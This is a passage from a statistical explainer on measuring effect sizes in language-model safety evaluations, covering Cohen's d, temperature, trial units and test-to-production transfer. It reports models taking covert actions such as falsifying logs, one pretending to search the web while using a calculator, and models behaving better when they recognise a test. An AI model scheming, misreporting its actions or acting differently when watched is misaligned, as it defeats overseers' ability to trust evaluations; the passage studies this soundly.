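With angles in radians, this gives 0.738 − 0.127 = 0.61. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a change of one percentage point is easier to detect. The standard error of h is about √(1/n0 + 1/n1) at any rates, so changes with the same h are about equally easy to detect with the same number of trials. A rise from 1% to 3% has an h of 0.15, the same as a rise from 50% to 57.4%. This makes h useful for planning a test, but an equal h does not imply that the two changes are equally harmful.

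The third method converts the odds ratio:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

The logarithm of o3's odds ratio is −3.62, which the formula converts to −1.99, a reduction of about 2.0 standard deviations. The formula assumes that each yes-or-no verdict comes from an underlying continuous score and that the grader records a failure when the score passes a threshold. It also assumes that the scores have the same spread in both conditions and follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The factor √3/π converts the log-odds into standard deviations of that distribution.

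| Method | Covert actions, o3 (13% to 0.4%) | Chat Deception (31.4% to 14.2%) | Appropriate diagnoses (33.3% to 68.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct d | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's h | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| d from the odds ratio | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The last column, from the psychiatric study, compares the shares of interviews after which the grader rated the list of diagnoses as appropriate or better. Schmidgall and colleagues report the h of 0.72 themselves. Both rates are in the middle of the range, and the three methods give nearly the same value. For covert actions, where one rate is close to zero, the values differ by a factor of almost four. The psychiatric result is the largest of the three results by direct d and by h, but the covert-action result is by far the largest after conversion from the odds ratio.

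The methods differ so much because they treat rare events differently. If training had eliminated covert actions, direct d would have risen only to 0.55 and h to 0.74, while the conversion from the odds ratio would have been infinite. The baseline therefore limits direct d much as it limits the absolute difference. Glass's version, which divides by the original model's standard deviation, gives 0.37 for both covert actions and Chat Deception, although the other methods agree on which effect is larger.

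Converting from the odds ratio helps with pooling because, if the conversion's assumptions hold, a strict grader and a lenient one will find the same d. They only place the threshold at different points on the same scale. Hobbhahn guessed that a looser count might double both of o3's rates. That would raise direct d from 0.52 to 0.80 and h from 0.61 to 0.89, but the converted value would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1.

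Its weakness is that the result for a rare behaviour depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, which cannot be inferred from the two rates. With a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the same fall from 13% to 0.4% corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations, a quarter less. Assuming a continuous score also makes more sense for flattery, which comes in degrees, than for falsifying a log.

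Readers also can't safely convert these values into the percentages that apply to normally distributed scores. For such scores, a d of 0.52 would mean that a random trial of the original o3 scores worse than a random trial of the trained version about 64% of the time, and a d of 2.0 would mean 92%. In the actual yes-or-no data, the original model does worse in 12.9% of such pairs, the trained version does worse in 0.3%, and the other 86.7% are ties. Counting half the ties as cases where the original does worse raises its figure to only 56%.

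## What does the standard deviation mean for a language model?

Cohen's d and its variants express a change in standard deviations, so their meaning depends on what varied. In most psychology experiments, the standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another. If a therapy lowers anxiety with a d of 0.5, the average patient improved by half the typical difference between a person and the average. A language model's scores can vary between prompts, between samples from the same prompt, between runs of a whole evaluation or between models. The evaluator largely decides which of these the standard deviation includes.

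*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of right-or-wrong answers into parts due to the question, its wording and the run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the evaluator could have chosen other, equally good questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Evaluators need to account for both if they want to generalise beyond a fixed set of questions; otherwise, they need only the prediction noise.

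### How averaging raises d

Suppose an evaluator draws k samples for each prompt and uses their average as the prompt's score. Let B be the variance between the prompts' true averages, and W the variance of single samples around the average for their prompt. Averaging k independent samples divides W by k, but it leaves B unchanged because all the samples share a prompt. Therefore

standard deviation = √(B + W / k)

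d = mean difference / √(B + W / k)

For a mean difference of 1 and W = 4:

| Samples averaged per prompt (k) | d with varied prompts (B = 1) | d with near-identical prompts (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 5.00 |

Within each column, the model behaves identically in every row. With varied prompts, averaging raises d from just below Cohen's threshold for a medium effect to well above the one for a large effect, but B keeps d below 1. When the prompts are nearly identical, averaging can raise d without limit.

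The formula comes from a psychology paper, *Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2019). The paper reanalysed an experiment in which a misleading cue slowed 38 people's reactions by an average of 51 milliseconds. A typical person's reaction times had a standard deviation of 151 milliseconds from trial to trial, but the true size of the slowdown had a standard deviation of only 41 milliseconds between people. With at least 200 trials per person in each condition, d was 1.2. The formula gives a d of about 0.33 for a single trial per person. No number of trials could have raised d above 51/41, or 1.24, because more trials don't reduce the differences between people. For a model, the ceiling depends on how varied the evaluator's prompts are.

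Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts can remove the ceiling. If a change shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, B cancels out of the differences and only the sampling variance, 2W/k, remains. In the example above, the paired measure d_z would be 0.35 with one sample per prompt and 3.5 with 100.

Averaging the responses to each prompt also changes d for yes-or-no behaviour. Suppose one model misbehaves in 90% of samples on half the prompts and in 10% on the other half, while another misbehaves in 50% of samples on every prompt. Both have a harm rate of 50%. If each response counts separately, an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points gives a d of about 0.2 for either model. If the evaluator averages 25 responses per prompt, the same reduction gives a d of about 0.25 for the first model and 1.0 for the second.

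Averaging over several questions also raises d. In the study of gender stereotypes by Choi and colleagues, the d of 2.04 for Claude Opus 4.5 in Korean was for the average of 16 questions about emotionality. On single questions d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, and on averages of four questions from 1.00 to 1.44. The gap between women and men averaged 0.41 points at all three levels, but the standard deviation fell from about 0.57 on a typical question to 0.20 on the full scale. For Korean people d also rises, from between 0.18 and 0.36 on four questions to 0.41 on all 16, so a comparison between the model and people should use the same number of questions for both.

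Choi and colleagues also shuffled the question order and the meaning of the numbers on the answer scale in every run, so that the model could not rely on learned associations with particular numbers. This is good practice, but the shuffling probably caused some of the variation between runs. With a fixed order and scale, the same stereotype might well have had a larger d.

### An effect size of 10.98

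Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested whether worked examples in the prompt help models sort news articles into four topics. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.525 without examples and 0.866 with two. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken classifications. Dwivedi and Soni reported a d of 10.98 for the improvement.

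They recognised that this was extraordinary and gave two reasons for it. The means were far apart, and the model failed so consistently without examples that its scores had almost no variance. They also warned that the scores were not normally distributed, and advised readers to treat the figure as a sign of a very large effect rather than a precise quantity.

The second reason does not fit the trial unit they name. Their formula uses the mean and variance of the scores for individual articles, of which there were 200. For answers scored 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √[p × (1 − p)], where p is the success rate. Treating the F1 scores as success rates, which is only an approximation, gives standard deviations of 0.50 without examples and 0.34 with two. The first of these is about as large as a standard deviation of such scores can be. Pooling the two gives 0.427, so

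d = (0.866 − 0.525) / 0.427 = 0.80

That is still a large effect by Cohen's labels, but it is less than a tenth of the published one. A d of 10.98 requires a denominator of about 0.031, which is close to the standard error of the average score (0.427 / √200 = 0.030). The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, not variation between articles.

Two other results in the paper also suggest that d was calculated with a standard error in the denominator instead of a standard deviation. Dwivedi and Soni reported a d of 1.70 for Gemini Flash Lite and 2.14 for GPT-4o-mini, but neither improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and 0.12). With 200 articles per condition, effects that large would be unmistakable. Dividing them by √200 gives 0.12 and 0.15, and an ordinary t-test would then give p-values of 0.23 and 0.13, almost exactly the published ones. The use of a standard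 error is an inference from the published figures, but it accounts for all three effect sizes.

Such a calculation treats the whole 200-article test as one trial in the averaging formula, so d grows with the length of the test. With 800 articles, the same improvement would have a d of about 22.

### Models vary less than people

Even when the trial unit is the same, a model can have a much larger d than people do, because its answers vary less. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same cognitive-science experiments that people had taken, sampling each model repeatedly at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). GPT-5.2's answers to a given question varied 72% as much as people's. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

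If these percentages apply to standard deviations, the same gap between two conditions would give a d about 1.4 times as large for GPT-5.2 as for people, and ten times as large for Claude Opus. On some questions, the models' answers did not vary. In one experiment, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the program that generated them was likely to produce 41. Only 18% of the 11 participants said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run.

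In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) repeated 14 psychology studies with four models. They drew 1,000 responses for each experimental setup, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. For Mistral 7B at temperature 0.1, they could calculate an effect size for only five of the 14 studies, mostly because the model gave the same answer every time. The number rose to 11 at temperature 1.0 but fell back to five at 1.5, because random word choices made many responses unusable.

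They counted the cases without variation as failed replications. This is reasonable if a model gives the same answer in both conditions, since the difference is then zero. But the standard deviation within each condition is also zero if a model always answers 2 in one condition and always 5 in the other, and that is a very clear effect with an infinite d.

Effect sizes were very large when the models' responses varied little. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4, the largest of which was 21.6. No effect among people exceeded 2.0 in the original studies or in Many Labs 2, which repeated them with new participants. In a study of how generous people consider different gifts, Qwen 2 7B's effect size fell from 15.7 at a temperature of 0.1 to 1.84 at 0.5, 1.16 at 1.0 and 0.79 at 1.5. All four effects were in the opposite direction to the human result.

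### What temperature does to an effect

Sampling divides a model's scores for the possible answers by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies the lead of the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a model chooses between 3 and 4 on a rating scale, and an experimental manipulation raises the score for 4 by 2 relative to the score for 3. In the first example below, answer 3 leads by 1 before the manipulation and answer 4 leads by 1 after it. In the second, answer 3 leads by 3 before and by 1 after.

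| Temperature | Mean difference, favourite changes | d | Mean difference, favourite stays the same | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.35 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 148 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Lowering the temperature makes d grow very large if the manipulation changes the model's most likely answer, and shrink towards zero if it doesn't. With 1,000 responses at a temperature of 0.1, the less likely answer would probably never appear in either example, and it would be impossible to calculate a finite d.

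The mean difference also depends on temperature, although it can't exceed the length of the scale. Saynova and colleagues expected temperature to affect only the variance, and the spread of answers did increase with temperature. However, for Llama 3 8B in a study of tempting fate, the standardised effect went from −4.42 at a temperature of 0.1 to +0.24 at 1.5. Standard deviations are never negative, so the sign could change only if the order of the two means changed. This can happen on a scale with three or more answers, because the means mostly reflect the most likely answer in each condition at a low temperature, but average over many answers at a higher one. Reporting raw differences avoids the extreme values of d, but evaluators still need to state the temperature.

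### Choosing a denominator

The easiest remedy is to state the trial unit and keep it fixed. Aoki and colleagues, for example, specify that the sample sizes in their formula for d are numbers of sentences. A single response is usually the best unit for describing a model's behaviour, because a user normally sees one reply, not the average of 100. Evaluators can still draw many samples per prompt to estimate B and W precisely. If they publish both, readers can convert between units. In the averaging example, a d of 0.98 at k = 100 becomes 0.45 for single responses.

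The standard deviation depends on more than the unit it is computed over. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions, prompt wordings and repeated samples as random sources of variance, whose contribution shrinks as evaluators average over more of them. Temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method are fixed choices, and more data of the same kind does not average out their effects. The paper recommends reporting how the result changes with these choices alongside the main estimate. Two teams that both use single responses as the unit can therefore get different values of d from the same model if their prompts or temperatures differ.

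Another option is to divide the model's mean difference by the standard deviation among people. This suits claims that compare models with people. It would have kept every effect in the psychology replications finite, and temperature would have affected only the mean difference. If the standard deviation among Korean respondents were 0.5 points, for example, Claude's d of 2.04 would fall to 0.82.

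When d is calculated using the standard deviation of human scores, it doesn't describe how much the model's own outputs overlap, so readers can't convert it into the chance that one response scores higher than another. It also depends on which people the researchers choose, since a more uniform group gives a larger d. For many behaviours, such as falsifying a log during an automated task, no human data exist.

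Asking a model to predict the spread of human answers could fill some of these gaps. In Wu and colleagues' text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's predicted distributions were much closer to the human ones than its own repeated answers were, with median distances of 0.11 and 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match. But Wu and colleagues point out that this measures the model's prediction about people, not the variability of its own behaviour. Any errors in the prediction would also affect a denominator calculated from it.

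The standard deviation can also come from random changes to the model, rather than from variation among people. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) changed models' attitudes to risk by adding a vector to the models' internal activations, a technique known as steering. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no variation between samples to divide by. Instead, they steered each model in eight random directions and used the standard deviation of the resulting changes as their unit. Vectors derived from a model's own choices in gambling-like tasks changed its behaviour in those tasks by a median of 42.1 units. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed it by 0.7 units, below the 3.5 that the researchers required to count an effect as different from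 random steering.

Dividing by this denominator shows whether a vector has more effect than a random vector of the same strength. But a reader cannot tell from 42.1 units how much more risk the model took. The same change in behaviour also gives a larger standardised effect in a model that random vectors barely affect, which complicates comparisons between models. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in raw log-odds and found the same pattern.

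When every condition uses the same meaningful scale, raw units are simpler and safer. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models 68 questions in English and compared the length of their answers in English and Norwegian. They drew one response per question in each condition. Three of the models show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge:

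| Model | Mean words, English answer | Mean words, Norwegian answer | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 542.5 | 157.1 | 385 | 4.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 170.9 | 126.2 | 45 | 1.52 |
| Phi-4 | 324.0 | 213.5 | 110 | 0.78 |

Claude's d is almost twice Phi-4's because Claude's answers varied less in length, even though Phi-4's answers shortened by more than twice as many words and by a larger percentage (34% against 26%). Pooling all five models gives a d of 1.32, which is lower than four of the five models' individual values, because the pooled standard deviation also includes the large differences in length between models.

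Results in raw units can't be combined across different scales, which was the best reason to standardise. The unit must also mean the same thing in both conditions. Across the five models, the Norwegian answers were 52% shorter in words but only 25% shorter in tokens. Norwegian often uses one word where English uses two, and tokenisers designed mainly for English split Norwegian words into more pieces. Yes-or-no behaviours seldom need standardising, since harm rates are already on a common scale. An evaluator who must pool them with rubric scores can report the two rates alongside d.

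## Does a reduction on a test carry over to ordinary use?

A reader who has both harm rates can calculate any of the measures, but only for the prompts in the test. A company that deploys the model needs to know what will happen with its users, most of whose prompts are much easier. The choice between absolute and relative measures therefore depends partly on whether the difference or the ratio measured on a hard test is closer to the effect in ordinary use. Few developers publish enough data to determine this, but OpenAI has released partial figures for both hard tests and ordinary use since October 2025.

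### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three results for each of three domains. Automated graders scored the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per domain. OpenAI also estimated how much unwanted responses had fallen in real use of ChatGPT. Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

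| Domain | Unwanted responses on the test | Absolute difference | Relative reduction on the test | Reduction in production | Reduction found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (psychosis, mania) | 73% to 8% | 65 points | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 14 points | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 47 points | 94% | 80% | 42% |

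The absolute differences cannot have carried over. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.03% heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If unwanted responses followed only such messages, and the August model had responded badly to all of them, the production reductions would have prevented 6.5, 32.5 and 24 unwanted responses per 100,000 messages respectively. The largest of these is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 14 to 65 points on the tests. These upper limits are rough because OpenAI's prevalence estimates are uncertain and may not cover exactly the same conversations as the reductions.

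The relative reductions are much closer, but 89% and 65% differ more than they seem to. On the mental health test, 11% of the unwanted responses remained after the update, while in production 35% remained, about three times as many. For emotional reliance, the shares were 6% and 20%. For self-harm they were 39% and 35%, so the improvement was slightly larger in production. Using the test's risk ratios to predict the production results would have been almost right for self-harm, but would have underestimated the remaining share by a factor of about three in the other two domains.

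Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI measured the two reductions. The production figures count responses that did not fully comply with its guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests count responses containing content that its policies disallow. A response can avoid such content without fully complying with the guidelines. The production figure for self-harm also includes the effect of safeguards that OpenAI added alongside the new model.

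OpenAI did not publish the production baselines, so readers can't convert the percentages into harm averted. About 500 of every million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. A 65% reduction would prevent about 29 bad responses per million messages if the August model had responded badly to 9% of those 500, but about 3 if it had responded badly to 1%.

The clinicians' figures are even harder to compare. The clinicians found the largest reduction for self-harm, which had the smallest reduction in the automated test. GPT-4o may have given fewer unwanted responses than the August version of GPT-5, which would make the reduction smaller for the same final rate. The clinicians may also have applied stricter standards than the automated graders, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These explanations can't be separated without the clinicians' rates for each model.

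### The same models measured again

On 12 November, OpenAI published new test scores for the same August and October versions in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The table compares these scores with the exact scores from the October addendum, which splits self-harm into two tests.

| Test | Unwanted responses, October report | Relative reduction | Unwanted responses, November report | Relative reduction |
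|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% | 90% | 74.9% to 5.6% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% | 95% | 31.2% to 1.4% | 96% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7% | 47% | 10.7% to 10.7% | 0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% | 44% | 14.2% to 5.7% | 60% |

The relative reduction on the emotional reliance test is the best example here of a stable ratio. It barely changed in the November report, even though the August model's harm rate was 18 points lower and the absolute difference shrank from 47 to 30 points. But on the self-harm intent test, a 47% reduction disappeared. OpenAI had warned that the two new tests, on mental health and emotional reliance, might change, but it did not explain the changes in the self-harm scores. If a relative reduction can change this much between two reports on the same pair of models, a single test result is weak evidence of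 the reduction in ordinary use.

### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It did this because newer models had come close to perfect scores on its older tests, which could no longer measure progress. But choosing prompts this way favours later models.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each time it answers any of 1,000 prompts. An evaluator runs each prompt once and builds a test from the roughly 200 prompts on which the model failed. The failure rate on those original responses is 100% by construction, but if the evaluator runs the same model on the test, it will fail on only about 40 prompts. A developer who compared the new responses with the original ones would report an 80% reduction without having changed the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: cases chosen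 for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again.

The remedy for this kind of selection is to draw new responses from the old model too. OpenAI ran the August version on the new tests after building them, which should have removed most of the effect. But new responses do not remove the advantage of a model that simply fails in different places. Suppose the old model always fails on the same 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The new model also fails on 1,000, but only 400 of them are the same:

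| Prompts | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on which the old model fails | 1,000 (100%) | 400 (40%) |
| 9,000 others | 0 (0%) | 600 (6.7%) |
| All 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

On a test made of prompts the old model failed, the new model's failure rate is 60% lower, which is also 60 percentage points lower because the old model fails every prompt. In ordinary use, neither model is safer than the other. The relative reduction, the absolute reduction and the odds ratio are equally misleading because the prompts were selected for the old model's failures. A test made of prompts the new model failed would favour the old model by the same amount.

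The October results fit this explanation. Reductions were 90% and 95% on the new tests of mental health and emotional reliance, compared with 47% and 44% on the older self-harm tests. The results don't prove it, because OpenAI had already worked on self-harm and may have had less left to fix. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the model and to define an unwanted response, so the model may have improved most on the kinds of conversation in the tests.

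OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models are expected to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat those models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Those prompts help to show whether GPT-6 Astra can resist attacks other than those it trained on, but they do not make the comparison with older models fair.

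### Test scores beside production rates

The most detailed comparison so far is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). It reports test results and production rates for four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The tests are the same kind as those in the October update. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in every category with failures on the test.

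| Category | Unsafe on the test | Relative change | Unsafe per 100,000 replies in production | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −53% |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −20% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 to 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 to 24.9 | +26% |
| Violence | 14.5% to 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 to 11.4 | +1% |
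| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 to 5.0 | −9% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 to 88.7 | +67% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 to 7.2 | −23% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on all eight tests. In production, it did better in five categories, each time by a smaller percentage than on the test, and worse in the other three. When a test gets the direction of change wrong, switching measures doesn't help, because the difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio always show the same direction of change.

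The other two model changes bring the number of comparisons to 24. In every one, the change in percentage points was at least 70 times as large on the test as in production. The risk ratios carried over much better, with a median discrepancy of a factor of about 1.8, but predicting no change, without using the tests, would have given a median discrepancy of only about 1.3. Some of the discrepancy is due to chance, since a rate of 5 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations means only ten unsafe replies.

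Production rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in the median category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models. Users' requests change over time, and OpenAI sometimes updates a model's instructions after release. A reduction in production, such as the 65% in the October update, can therefore result from changes in traffic as well as in the model.

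An evaluator can allow for a ratio that shrinks by a consistent amount between test and production. Williams and colleagues fitted the relationship

production rate = C × (test rate)^α

separately for each category, using the three earlier models. If α is 1, the risk ratio carries over exactly. If α is 0.5, a 75% reduction on the test becomes a 50% reduction in production. The figures from the October update imply values of about 0.5 for mental health, 1.1 for self-harm and 0.6 for emotional reliance, so no single correction would have worked for all three.

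The fitted formulas did not predict GPT-5.4's rates reliably. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, and the formula predicted 0.7 unsafe replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The prediction for harassment was closer, at 47.6 compared with an actual rate of 63.4.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues proposed a more direct method called deployment simulation, in which the new model rewrites the last reply in each of a random sample of real conversations with its predecessor. OpenAI used this method to test GPT-5.5. The share of unwanted replies is a forecast of the rate in production, so nobody has to assume that a difference or ratio measured on a test will carry over.

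OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predictions from simulated deployment with those from difficult tests. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of disallowed content in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult tests. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

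Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed too much from the production environment. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

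Other OpenAI releases have had conflicting results on tests and in live traffic. GPT-5.1 Instant gave twice as many unwanted responses as its predecessor on the mental health test (11.7% against 5.6%), but early measurements on live traffic suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of unwanted messages in simulated conversations about self-harm tripled from one model to the next, from 3.3% to 9.9%. In experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase, and it said it would investigate the disparity.

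*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in risk between tests and real use for Ash, a mental health support chatbot whose maker employs most of the researchers. On one set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave a direct answer in 11% of runs, which the researchers counted as a failure. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed only three in which a user mentioned self-injury and the system offered no crisis resources. But the tests used the model alone, while a separate system that detects signs of risk also protected real users.

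The real-world rate for Ash also depends on the denominator. Three failures are 0.015% of all conversations but 0.38% of those that an automated judge flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. If an update halved the failures, both rates would halve, but the absolute difference would be 25 times as large for the flagged conversations as for all conversations. Stamatis and colleagues studied only one version of Ash in real use, so their results don't show whether a reduction on the tests would carry over to ordinary use.

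### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In the anti-scheming study, the share of trials in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after the training, and the share for o4-mini rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Adding sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" to the models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models took covert actions. OpenAI therefore cautioned that greater awareness of being tested might confound the results.

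The published figures limit how much of the reduction this stated awareness can explain. Suppose every trial in which the trained o3 mentioned being evaluated would otherwise have ended in a covert action. Its rate of covert actions after training would then have been 4.9% (0.4% + 4.5%), still 62% below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the same assumption gives 5.8%, which is 33% below the original 8.7%. So stated awareness cannot account for the whole effect in either model, although it could account for more than half of it in o4-mini. The figures give no such limit for awareness that a model does not put into words.

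Awareness affects the two kinds of measure differently. Let a be the share of trials in which a model recognises the test and, as a result, behaves perfectly:

harm rate on the test = (1 − a) × harm rate when unaware

Let a be the share of test trials in which the model recognises that it is being tested, and suppose it never misbehaves in those trials. If a is the same before and after a change, it cancels out of the risk ratio but makes the absolute difference smaller than it would be in ordinary use. If the change raises a, the ratio is wrong as well. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials when it is unaware of being tested, and training leaves this rate unchanged but raises a from 20% to 60%. The harm rate on the test falls from 8% to 4%, a 50% reduction, while the rate in ordinary use stays at 10%.

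Models can now identify most tests easily. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, including those from the anti-scheming study, but only 5.4% of real conversations. While working, it reasoned explicitly about being evaluated much less often, in 1.2% and 26.8% of trials in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. These results suggest that how often a model mentions being tested may greatly understate how often it could notice, though recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model behaves differently in it.

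This problem is probably smaller for the October update, because OpenAI took its test conversations from production traffic. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of simulated deployment conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The problem has grown for tests in artificial settings. Apollo Research, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, given how often it was aware of being evaluated.

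### From one trial to many

Even a harm rate that carries over exactly describes only one trial, while users and companies run a model many times. If trials are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to o3's covert actions, which the anti-scheming training reduced from 13% to 0.4% of trials.

| Number of trials | At least one covert action, original o3 | At least one covert action, trained o3 | Relative reduction | Absolute difference |
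|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% | 12.6 points |
| 10 | 75% | 3.9% | 95% | 71 points |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 33% | 67% | 67 points |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2% | 2 points |

The relative reduction in the probability of at least one unsafe response shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows, because the original model's probability can't rise above 100% while the trained model's keeps rising. The absolute difference first grows and then shrinks. Only the safe-response ratio follows a simple rule. Over n trials, it equals the single-trial ratio raised to the power n.

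The expected number of covert actions still falls by 97% for any number of trials. In 100 trials, it falls from 13 to 0.4. The expected number is the better measure when harms add up, as with wrong answers that each waste an hour of someone's time. The chance of at least one failure is better when a single failure does most of the damage, such as an agent publishing a company's passwords.

For very rare events, the relative reduction is nearly the same over many trials as over one. When n × p is small, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is approximately n × p, so n cancels out of the ratio. If both of o3's rates were a thousand times lower, the chance of a covert action in 100 trials would fall from 1.3% to 0.04%, which is still a reduction of 97%.

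Comparing success rates measured over different numbers of attempts can show a large effect where there is none. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from jailbreak research where one method was allowed 392 attempts at each harmful request and the other was allowed one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A test report therefore needs to state how many attempts each rate covers.

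The number of messages matters in the same way. OpenAI's self-harm rates for successive models, 3.3% and 9.9%, were per message. In a conversation with ten replies, the chance of at least one unwanted reply would be 29% for the first model and 65% for the second, if the replies were independent. The risk ratio would fall from 3 per message to 2.3 per conversation, while the absolute difference would grow from 6.6 to 36 percentage points. OpenAI's standard tests judge only the final reply, so their rates are not directly comparable with the per-message or the per-conversation rates.

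Independence is a strong assumption, because failures tend to cluster. Suppose one model fails on 10% of attempts at every prompt, while another always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have a single-attempt harm rate of 10%. After ten attempts at each prompt, the first model will have failed at least once on about 65% of prompts, but the second on only 10%. An evaluator who wants a cumulative rate should therefore measure it directly or publish the rate for each prompt.

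Across a whole deployment, the chance of at least one failure is often uninformative. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes that even rare behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. Suppose training reduces the rate of a failure from one in a million uses to three in 100 million. Over a billion uses, the expected number of failures falls from 1,000 to 30, but at least one is practically certain in either case. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri point out that a failure this rare will seldom appear before release. A test with 10,000 trials would have about a 1% chance of finding one before the training and about 0.03% after it, so it would most likely find none in either version.

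## How small counts and grading errors distort each measure

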